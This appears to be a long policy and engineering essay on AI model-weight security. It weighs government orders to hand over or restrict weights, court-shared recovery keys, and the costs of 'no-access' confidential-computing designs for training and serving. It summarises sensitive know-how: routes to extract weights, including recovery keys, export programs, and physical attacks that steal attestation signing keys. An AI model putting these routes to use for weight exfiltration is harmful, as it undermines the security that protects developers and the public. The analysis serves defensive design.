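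The public learned little about the order at first. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department normally keeps such letters private and has mostly used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The article suggested that the order's legal basis was a power over exports that might help develop weapons of mass destruction. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress wrote that they understood the department had relied on powers over emerging technologies. Bloomberg printed the order on 16 June. Lawyers still disagree about whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog.

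The department didn't consult other agencies either. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of its export controls, told a congressional hearing that the law didn't require it to, S&P Global (2026) reports.

If new code takes effect only after a week, a government that can demand compliance in 90 minutes would still have to wait for the copy, which would give a court some time. A quorum spread across countries might have less effect. American export rules restrict access by foreign nationals even inside the United States, as Hengesbaugh explains in *Thought for the week*. They also require the same permission to send someone a decryption key as to send the software it opens, if the sender knows that the key will release the software. A single share of a key opens nothing, so it isn't clear whether sending one abroad needs a licence.

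An order like the one in June could even prevent a recovery. Suppose five employees hold shares of a root key, any three of them can restore it, and three of the five are foreign nationals. If the order barred those three from taking part, the other two couldn't restore the key after a fire.

The June directive was also reversible, because the department lifted the controls after 18 days and Anthropic restored access the next day. An order to surrender weights would not be reversible, because if the government changed its mind and returned the disk, nobody could prove that it had kept no copy. This is a good reason to want a slow access path, even if it can't stop an order forever.

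### Orders for the weights themselves

No government is publicly known to have ordered a developer to hand over a model's weights. This is weak evidence that none has. The public learned of the June directive because Anthropic announced it, and a company under a secrecy order couldn't make such an announcement. Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026) that the US administration had still not published its framework for AI models, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

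The known cases involve requests for access. In June 2026 the US government was reportedly urging Meta to share its models for review (Moon, 2026, *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*). An executive order of 2 June created a voluntary pre-release review of up to 30 days. After the export directive, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and provide staff to help test them. OpenAI did deliver o3's weights to Los Alamos, a government laboratory, but under a partnership.

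American law probably makes it easier to stop weights from moving than to seize them. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could block a transfer abroad under export controls or emergency economic powers, without asking Congress. He would need Congress's consent to take private property, and Redwood Research says the sections of the Defense Production Act that once allowed this have expired. But a government can back a request with the threat of blocking transfers. Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, said it would probably impose export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate".

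A developer that can export its weights in an afternoon would find it hard to refuse a government request for them. A no-access design protects the weights because the developer can't hand them over, but the government could still block the developer's models in retaliation, which may leave the business worse off.

Courts can limit government pressure on AI companies, but slowly and unevenly. After a dispute over military use of its models, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that one court permanently blocked a key designation, while an appeals court upheld another that lets the department remove the company's products from its systems.

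Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents don't show whether it complies with the law, or when the Commission wants to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access through an API (an interface for sending the model requests) or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

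The article doesn't mention weights. The Commission could argue that "technical means" covers them, and a developer could reply that evaluators can do their work through an API. The article allows access only for evaluation, so it would be a poor basis for ordering a developer to supply a model for a state's own use. No request for weights under the article is publicly known.

### Seizing the machines

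Some people would say that removing recovery keys achieves little, because a state could instead order staff to sign an export program or send agents to take the machines. This is true of a developer that removes its recovery keys but leaves code approval unchanged, since the order would take only a few days longer to carry out.

A government would find it hard to get the weights by seizing the machines. Machines that lose power lose the weights in their memory, and their disks contain only encrypted files. In Meta's design for 100,000 GPUs, each server would hold about a thousandth of the model. Government agents would have to attack the hardware while it was running, or make it accept the decryption keys again.

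University teams showed in autumn 2025 that part of this is feasible. They published three attacks on protected memory in Intel and AMD server processors, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each attack requires physical access to the machine and a small device placed between the processor and its memory. The teams built these devices for less than $1,000 each. In the most serious cases, the teams extracted the key that a processor uses to sign its attestation reports. Intel and AMD replied that their products don't claim to protect against such physical attacks.

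None of the attacks read the memory inside a GPU, where most of a running model's weights are. But someone with a stolen attestation key can make an ordinary computer look like a protected one and ask the key service for every data key. An attack on a single seized server could then decrypt the whole checkpoint.

The key service can reduce this risk by accepting only chips on a fixed list and removing any chip that stops reporting for, say, a day. The removal has to be automatic, since staff under orders wouldn't do it. Removal doesn't help if the specialists work in the developer's own data centre, where the server would keep reporting. HSMs can erase their keys when they detect someone opening the case, but ordinary GPU servers don't have this protection.

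The times in the table are rough estimates, which assume that all the staff obey.

| Route to the weights | Who has to act | Time | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery key or edited key policy | One engineer or a quorum | Minutes to a day | No person having such a key or permission |
| Export program | A programmer, the approvers and an operator | Days | Keeping code approval separate from the keys, with a cap on output |
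| Physical attack on the chips | Government specialists | Weeks or months, and it may fail | Tamper-resistant hardware |
| Firmware with a hidden weakness | The chip manufacturer's staff | Weeks or months | A vault that accepts no updates |
| A way into the next vault | The developer's engineers | Until the next migration | Outsiders who can refuse a bad design |

Removing the recovery key is therefore a useful first step. Each route that the developer closes leaves the government with one that needs more time or rarer skills. An official with an urgent request can use the first route at short notice, but would need a budget and a plan for the third. Closing routes stops being worthwhile only if the developer closes the difficult ones and leaves an easy one open.

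### The case for keeping a path

Many people think a developer should be able to obey a lawful order for its weights. James Comey made the general argument in 2014, when he was director of the FBI and phones were starting to be encrypted so that even the companies that made them couldn't unlock them. He said that nobody should be beyond the law, and that the public, not companies, should decide where the limits lie.

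The argument for government access may be stronger for AI models than for phones. A phone contains one person's private life, while a model belongs to a company and could affect millions of people. If a model helped someone carry out a serious attack, investigators might need to examine it in ways its developer hadn't foreseen. Citizens might also worry about a private company controlling a very powerful model that no public body can inspect. And a government at war might think it absurd that a domestic company had deliberately made itself unable to help.

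How much weight this carries depends on what the government needs.

| What a government may want | Would a no-access design allow it? |
|---|---|
| To stop a dangerous model | Yes, the staff can switch it off |
| To use the model | Yes, through an account |
| To test it for dangerous abilities | Mostly, with programs that run inside and release only results |
| To train it further for its own purposes | Only if the approved software includes a way to do this |
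| To run it on an isolated network | Only on machines that the policy already accepts |
| To own a copy | No |

The strongest public interest is in stopping and testing a model, and neither requires a copy of the weights. Anthropic wrote in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a fair and transparent law. A developer could support such a law and still have a no-access design. For unforeseen tests, it could add a tool that lets investigators train the model on their own examples inside the protected machines, a common way to find abilities that a model does not normally show. Investigators who wanted to study the weights freely would still be worse off than with a developer that can access its weights.

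The rest of the dispute is about further training and ownership. Those who trust the government more than the company will want it to have both in an emergency. Others will point out that a copy of the weights held by an agency would lack the developer's safeguards and be hard for a court to supervise. They can also argue that other governments could demand access through a path built for lawful orders. Jennifer Granick, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, made this point about BitLocker, warning that foreign governments with poor human rights records also demand keys.

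A compromise would keep an access path but prevent the company or the executive branch from using it alone. The Clipper chip's keys would have been split between two agencies, but both were in the executive branch, so one president could have directed both. A developer could instead give one share of a recovery key to a court and another to an auditor who answers to the legislature, and keep a third itself, with all three needed to decrypt the weights. An official could then no longer get the weights just by sending the company a letter. The court would need a secure way to store its share and a judge on call who understood the request. A developer with offices in London and Tokyo would also have to explain to the British and Japanese governments why an American court had a share and their courts did not.

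## What a no-access design would cost

A developer that keeps no access path, not even one it shares with a court, accepts slower computing, longer repairs and chips it can't replace. Nobody has published what such a design would cost for a large training run, so this section combines published measurements with assumed prices.

The example is a training run the size of Meta's, on 32,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each, or about $1.5 million a day. Salpekar and colleagues counted 678 interruptions, a rate of 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers. With 4,000 servers, this implies a run of about 74 days and a computing bill of about $114 million. For a finished model, the example assumes that 32,000 GPUs answer users' requests all year, which costs about $560 million.

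### The price of each job

The table gives the extra cost of each degree compared with the first. The first three cost columns are for the 74-day run, and the last is for the finished model.

| Degree | Slower computing | Restoring | Debugging | Moving to new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Individual engineers can read the weights | None | None | None | None |
| 2. A quorum can read them | None | $22 million if the quorum approves every restart, otherwise almost nothing | $0.4 million | The cost of a meeting |
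| 3. Nobody reads them, but a quorum approves new code | $11 million to $30 million | About $1 million | $2 million to $11 million | $3 million for each week of testing and approval |
| 4. Nobody can read them or run new code on them | $11 million to $30 million | About $1 million | $11 million, or up to $114 million if a fault keeps coming back | $14 million a month, because the model can't move |

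The $22 million estimate for restoring at the second degree is based on 678 restarts, each costing $32,000 in idle GPU time if a quorum takes 30 minutes to meet. A developer can avoid nearly all of this cost by releasing keys automatically to attested machines.

Restoring stays cheap at the third and fourth degrees for the same reason. Protected machines load weights more slowly because the processor has to encrypt everything it sends to a GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 GB a second in protected mode and 51.6 GB a second without it. But if 8,192 GPUs share a 24-terabyte checkpoint, each loads only 2.9 GB, which takes less than a second even at the lower speed. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long attestation and start-up take, and each extra minute would cost about $720,000 over the 678 restarts. Doing without key shares held by staff also adds a small risk of losing the root key,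 with an expected cost of up to about $500,000 a year on the earlier assumptions.

The debugging figure for the second degree assumes seven investigations, with the run stopped each time for the hour a quorum needs to meet. The engineers can then open a shell and work as they would at the first degree.

### What protected mode does to a GPU

At the third and fourth degrees, the weights have to stay inside TEEs, so both slow computing by the same amount. The GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed, since data inside the chip's package doesn't need encryption. The delay comes from data and commands that travel between chips. In NVIDIA's protected mode, the GPU can't read the processor's protected memory directly. Instead, the processor encrypts each item and puts it in a shared staging area called the bounce buffer, where the GPU fetches it and then decrypts it. Results travel back the same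 way.

During inference, the processor sends the GPU a series of commands for every step of text generation. Asad and Grunseid found that each command took 15.7 microseconds in protected mode and 3.45 without it. A test program that sent 181 commands per step ran 2.4 times slower in protected mode. When they recorded the series once, as what NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph, the processor could replay it with a single command, and the slowdown fell to 4%.

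The processor also has to read each new token back from the GPU. Normally it prepares the next step during the copy, but in protected mode it waits for the copy to finish. This reduced a small model's throughput (tokens produced per second) on one GPU by 34% to 39%. Asad and Grunseid then tested software that moves the waiting to a separate thread, and a larger model on one GPU lost almost no throughput. Like Asad and Grunseid, *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) traces the slowdown to the link between processor and GPU. It found that the link caused a larger relative slowdown on Blackwell, the GPU generation that includes the B200 and B300, than on Hopper, the previous generation.

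Models spread over several GPUs lose little performance when the software suits protected mode. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 3% on eight B200s and 1.5% on four. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that a model with 397 billion parameters lost between 1.0% and 7.5% on B300s, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and their length.

*How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports a much wider range. One engine that NVIDIA had adapted lengthened the time between tokens by as little as 1%. vLLM, a popular engine that nobody had adapted, produced 30% to 48% fewer tokens when running a large model on eight B300s. A developer with a good software team should therefore expect the lower figures, and at 3% the example fleet would need another $17 million of GPU time a year.

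Training is harder to speed up because the GPUs also have to exchange data with one another at every step. They add up gradients with an all-reduce, an exchange that leaves every GPU holding the total of what all of them sent. Large models also run all-reduces inside each layer. Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic. The switch that connects the GPUs can normally do the adding, but on Blackwell it lies outside the protected area, so protected mode turns this feature off and the GPUs have to pass partial sums among themselves.

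| Workload on eight GPUs | Measured by | Cost of protected mode |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, adapted software, B200 | Asad and Grunseid | About 3% less throughput |
| Inference, adapted software, B300 | NVIDIA | 1.0% to 7.5% less throughput |
| Inference, unadapted software, B300 | Verma and Drean | 30% to 48% less throughput |
| Training, 16-bit numbers and a tuned mixture-of-experts model, B200 | Asad and Grunseid | Steps 11% to 13% longer |
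| Training, 8-bit numbers, B200 | Asad and Grunseid | Steps 24% longer |
| Fine-tuning all the weights, H200 and B300 | Verma and Drean | 18% to 21% less throughput |
| Fine-tuning a small added set of weights, H200 and B300 | Verma and Drean | 30% to 32% less throughput |

The cost table's range runs from 10%, Asad and Grunseid's rounded low figure, to 21%, the throughput loss Verma and Drean measured when fine-tuning all the weights. A 21% loss makes a run 27% longer, so a 74-day run would take 94 days. Fine-tuning a small added set of weights loses more throughput because the GPUs have less arithmetic to do between exchanges, but developers don't train new models that way.

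The two teams disagree on why training slows down. Asad and Grunseid attribute the slowdown to encrypting the traffic, which reduced the bandwidth of the exchanges they tested by about 10%. Verma and Drean found that each exchange also takes a fixed 10 to 15 microseconds longer. They saw nearly the same delay on Hopper GPUs, which don't encrypt the links between them, and suspect the GPU's closed firmware is the cause. If they are right, developers can reduce the total delay by combining small exchanges into larger ones, but only NVIDIA can eliminate it. Their training results come from one run in each mode. Both teams work for confidential computing companies, so independent measurements would be welcome.

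Older results look far worse. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) identified the link between processor and GPU as the bottleneck for inference. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on four GPUs. With protection, a step took 8.7 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for one version of GPT-2. Their software sent gradients in many small pieces, and the GPUs had to encrypt and check each piece several times in transit. Sending larger pieces reduced the slowdown for that model to about three times. These experiments explain why engineers expected protected training to be impractical, but the measurements on Blackwell have superseded them.

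### Traffic between servers

None of the measurements on current hardware covers more than one server, while the example run uses 4,000. Normally a server's network card reads GPU memory directly, through a feature called GPUDirect RDMA. Protected mode blocks this feature, so data has to go from the GPU to the processor, across the network to another processor, and from there to the other GPU. Asad and Grunseid describe this route but didn't measure how much it affects performance.

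At the 3.5 GB a second measured between processor and GPU, the detour would add about 0.27 seconds to a training step for every gigabyte that a GPU sends to another server, if the GPU can do nothing else meanwhile. That would be 1.3% of a 20-second step.

In Meta's design for 100,000 GPUs, each GPU holds about 244 million of the 2 trillion weights. At two bytes each, its share of the gradients is about 0.5 GB, and an all-reduce sends nearly twice that. For this exchange between replicas, the detour would therefore add only about 1% to each step. But each replica covers 1,024 servers, which also pass intermediate results to one another throughout the step. If those transfers came to 20 GB per GPU per step, the detour would make every step about 27% longer, which would double or triple the overhead of protected mode.

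That figure is probably pessimistic. Verma and Drean found that an ordinary copying method sustained 15 GB a second, while the usual fast method dropped to between 4 and 11. Engineers would also try to run the copying and the arithmetic at the same time. A new standard, TDISP, would let a GPU and a network card join the protected area directly and remove the detour, but the machines that Asad and Grunseid tested don't support it yet.

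NVIDIA is also enlarging the protected group of GPUs. It advertises its Vera Rubin NVL72 system as a single security domain of 72 GPUs with "near-unencrypted performance", which would keep more of the traffic off the slow path. This is the manufacturer's claim and isn't backed by training measurements. A run on 32,000 GPUs would also still need about 444 such systems to communicate with one another.

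### Seven investigations, one day longer each

The example assumes one investigation for each of the seven faulty servers in Meta's run. At the third degree, an engineer who wants to measure something new has to write a program, test it and have it signed. Suppose she checks six ideas before she finds the cause. If each check takes 20 minutes at a shell, the search takes two hours. If each check needs a new program that takes four hours to write, test and sign, the search takes 24 hours. It is therefore reasonable to assume that each investigation takes about a day longer.

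If the run stands still for that extra day, the cost is:

7 investigations × 1 day × $1.536 million = $10.8 million

This is about 9% of the computing cost of the whole run. The result depends heavily on the price of a GPU-hour. The last row uses the same cloud price as the earlier estimates for Llama 3.

| Price per GPU-hour | Each investigation 6 hours longer | 1 day longer | 3 days longer |
|---|---|---|---|
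| $1 | $1.3 million | $5.4 million | $16.1 million |
| $2 | $2.7 million | $10.8 million | $32.3 million |
| $4 | $5.4 million | $21.5 million | $64.5 million |
| $8.85 | $11.9 million | $47.6 million | $143 million |

The lowest price may become more relevant, because AI GPU lease prices are falling in at least some parts of the world, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*.

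But a developer rarely has to stop the whole run while engineers search. If the extra day stalls training only a fifth of the time, the $10.8 million falls to about $2.2 million. Meta's figures suggest that the lower figure is closer to what happens. Its run lost 3% to 5% of its time, or 2.2 to 3.7 days including all restarts, which is less than seven full-day stops would have taken.

Continuing to train is also risky, because a server that silently corrupts weights keeps doing so until somebody finds it. The team may then have to return to a checkpoint from before the damage. If this loses three days of work, repeating the training costs $4.6 million, more than the stalls cost.

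At the fourth degree, the engineer can't write new programs. She can use the diagnostic programs that the team approved before the run began, and if they find nothing, she can replace the suspect servers and go back to an earlier checkpoint. If the team has to repeat one day of training for each of the seven faults, the total cost is again $10.8 million. But if a fault keeps coming back, for example because it is in the training code, the team can't fix it during the run and would have to start again with corrected software, losing up to the full $114 million. A 5% chance of losing the whole run would add $5.7 million to the expected cost.

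### When nobody can change the code

The fourth degree uses the same hardware as the third and has the same slowdown, but the developer also gives up the power to approve new code, and with it the ability to add new diagnostics, make corrections or move to new chips.

A software fix can recover much of the throughput lost in protected mode. Asad and Grunseid's small model lost at least 34% of its throughput in that mode with the version of SGLang, a program for serving models, released at the time. The patched version lost almost nothing in their later test. A developer that had locked its serving software before the patch would have kept the slow version for as long as it served the model. If the whole example fleet lost 35% of its throughput, replacing that capacity would cost about $300 million a year in additional GPUs.

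New chips raise a similar problem. Suppose a new generation does the same work for 30% less money, so that moving the example fleet would save about $14 million a month. At the third degree, the developer loses about $3 million for each week it spends testing and approving the new software. At the fourth, it never gets the saving. Claude Opus 3 was in service for about 22 months. If a new chip arrived a year into a comparable model's service, the developer would lose $140 million in savings over the remaining ten months. The loss would be $47 million if the chips were 10% cheaper to use, and $234 million if they were 50% cheaper.

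These sums assume that demand for the model doesn't fall, but it usually does as customers move to newer models. A developer that owns its chips also saves less by replacing them than one that rents. The cost is limited because the developer could retrain the model on the new chips for about $114 million, before the slowdown from protected mode, although the new model wouldn't behave in quite the same way.

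A fixed policy also can't be corrected if it contains a mistake. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a standard that OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, has published for releasing weights only to approved hardware. Like the key services described earlier, the standard relies on attestation, so, as the article points out, it can't tell a chip's own signature from one that an attacker makes with a stolen signing key.

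OPAQUE's standard lets the owner of the weights withdraw access later, whereas a policy that nobody can change would keep accepting a stolen signing key. A developer could reduce this problem by letting staff remove chips and programs from the approved list but never add any. However, if researchers broke the security of every chip of the approved type, the developer would have to either keep trusting compromised hardware or remove it from the list and shut the model down permanently.

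A no-access design may lock in serious flaws more often than a careful team expects. Auditors found 28 issues, eight of them severe, in Meta's protected system for WhatsApp messages. Meta could repair them because it could still change the software. If the software had been locked before the audit, the severe issues would have been permanent.

### Costs without a good price

Slower research wastes GPU time, but most of the damage is that people learn less. A researcher who tries ten versions of an experiment in a day with shell access might manage two if each needs four hours of testing and signing. Over a month of 20 working days, that is 40 versions instead of 200, and nobody can know which of the missing 160 would have mattered.

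The SL5 draft reduces this loss by keeping most research outside the enclaves and their strict rules. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a powerful model inside the enclave could plan an experiment for less capable models outside to carry out. This works for a new training method that researchers can test on a small model, but less well for studying how the large model represents an idea or why it gives a strange answer, because that work requires the large model's own weights.

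Training across distant sites is another casualty. In the draft, each enclave must be in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Anything larger than the cap on outgoing data has to travel on encrypted disks. Suppose two sites each train a copy of the 2-trillion-weight model. At every step each site has to send the other its gradients, which take up 4 terabytes at two bytes per weight. With a step every 20 seconds, there are 4,320 steps a day:

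4 terabytes × 4,320 steps = about 17,000 terabytes a day

A cap of 1 GB a day is about 17 million times too small. A courier could carry one set of gradients a day on a couple of drives, but the two sites would combine their work once a day instead of 4,320 times. Thiergart and colleagues speculatively suggest daily exchanges of this kind for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves through trial and error. They acknowledge that training across distant sites may be infeasible and invite other ideas.

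How much this matters depends on whether the developer can fit its largest run in one place. Meta spreads its 100,000 GPUs over several nearby buildings. The draft mentions protected cables between buildings, so a campus like this might qualify as one facility. A developer that can't get enough electricity at one site would have to train a smaller model or take longer to train the same one. With half the GPUs, the 74-day run would take about 148 days. The computing bill would hardly change, but users would get the model ten weeks later.

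A no-access design also ties a developer to its chip supplier, because nobody can add another maker's chips to the policy once it is fixed. If the supplier raises its price by 10%, the example fleet costs another $56 million a year, and the developer cannot move its current weights to another maker's chips. VentureBeat names AMD's Helios as an open-standards alternative to NVIDIA's newest system, but the developer would have to approve Helios before fixing its policy, and write and test software for both systems.

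The supplier also controls how much the developer can find out. Verma and Drean saw the overhead of each command on Blackwell double when they went from one GPU to several, and wrote that NVIDIA could explain this better than they could. Thiergart and colleagues list gaps between current chips and their draft. For example, Blackwell relies on the processor's TEE to isolate its memory and check its code. Chips take years to design, so a developer that wants different security features has to ask for them while the manufacturer is still planning the chip.

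Today's products are also limited because they protect a model's developer from other parties, while a no-access design has to shut out the developer itself. OPAQUE's standard protects the developer from its customers. NVIDIA offers AI labs a "bare-metal" mode, without a layer of virtual machines, in which the lab operates and verifies the environment and the data centre's owner is shut out. A developer could use the same chips and attestation for a no-access design, but it would have to build the rest of the system and pay people to find its faults before it became permanent.

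Even without such faults, the model could become unavailable. According to NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, its protected containers don't prevent attacks that aim to stop a service, or secure the network and storage outside the TEE. An intruder who can't read the weights could still delete checkpoints. At the first degree, an engineer might find an old copy on somebody's disk, but in a no-access design any copy outside the system is useless without the key.

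### A model in training and a finished one

The costs fall differently on a model that is still in training and one that only answers requests.

Protected mode slows training by at least 10%, and possibly much more at full scale, but it slows serving by only a few percent with suitable software. The example training run restarts about nine times a day. When one copy of a finished model restarts, a developer that serves many copies can send requests to the others. If a served model's weights become corrupted in memory, the server can reload them from the stored file, but a damaged training run may have no recent undamaged copy.

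The larger difference is how often people need to change the code. Training teams change it constantly, as ByteDance's manual restarts show. To freeze all the code before a run, a developer would have to know in advance everything it would otherwise learn during the run. It could do this when repeating a successful run with the same software and chips. For a new and larger model, the chance of having to start again would be high.

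A finished model needs fewer changes, and developers can test its software thoroughly before locking it. But any errors that remain would last as long as the model. If the wrong setting that put Thai or Chinese characters into Claude's English answers had been part of locked software, Anthropic would have had to accept the stray characters or retire the model. A developer can reduce this problem by approving several versions of the software at the start, so that staff can at least switch to another one.

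Migration reverses the comparison, because the finished model is affected more than the training run. The example run lasts 74 days and never needs to move to new hardware, so a policy that accepts only the original chips doesn't affect it. Under the same policy, the finished model would have to run on outdated hardware for ten months or more.

These differences suggest different designs. For the training run, a developer could use the system described earlier, in which a small fixed core holds the keys and limits outgoing data while staff can still change the training code. It would hinder debugging about as much as the third degree does. At 1 GB a day, staff under orders could take out 74 GB over 74 days, enough for about 7% of a model compressed to 1 terabyte or for a smaller model that imitates it.

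A public service can't run under such a cap, so fixed software is more realistic there. After training, the model would have to move from the first design to the second under rules the developer set before training began. If the developer wrote the serving software only after training ended, as usually happens, someone would have to approve it then, and that person could receive an order.

### Speed and strictness

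Developers object to strict security mainly because it slows them down compared with their competitors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which uses security levels similar to RAND's. Where stolen weights would do less harm, the framework lists "substantial innovation costs" as a reason against a higher level. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends the fourth of RAND's five levels but says the whole field must adopt it together.

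The argument has some merit. With protected mode alone, the example run would finish 7 to 20 days later than the same run at a competitor without it. The delay would recur with every model, and customers can't see the security they are paying for. OpenAI's complaint in August 2026 that tighter security had delayed its research shows that security is already slowing work, well before anyone attempts a no-access design.

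The argument that developers should only act jointly is also convenient, since every developer can wait for the others. A developer that expects its rivals to hold back has the most to gain from going ahead. The argument supports regulation more than it supports doing nothing, because a law can impose the same delay on every developer in a country. But the law can't bind developers abroad, and supporters of speed would reply that a delay at home helps foreign competitors.

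Security advocates answer that the weights are becoming more valuable to steal. Thiergart and colleagues write that the value of the best models will come increasingly from automating research inside the company, which gives hostile states a stronger motive. If a developer saves three weeks and a rival then steals its weights, the rival gets the whole model and also benefits from the time saved.

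To address the objection about speed, the proposal calls for developers to start now on whatever takes years, such as secure buildings and chips, and to be able to switch on the full security level within six months of deciding to. Until then, researchers could work much as they do today. The draft credits contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, who don't necessarily endorse it. People within the companies seem to disagree with each other, as well as with outsiders.

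Preparing now and deciding later is a sensible defense against theft, because developers can often see theft becoming more likely. It works poorly for government orders, because once an order arrives it is too late to give up access. The developer would have to give up its access before it had any particular reason to, accepting certain delay and expense because an order might come.

A no-access design would also slow some safety work. The freedom to run new code lets staff export the weights, but it also lets them repair a security hole, test for a dangerous ability that nobody had thought of, or study why a model misbehaved. Thiergart and colleagues can keep that freedom because they are defending against a foreign state. A developer that also wants protection from its own government has to decide how much of it to give up, and the loss is greatest during training, when the developer knows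 least about the model.
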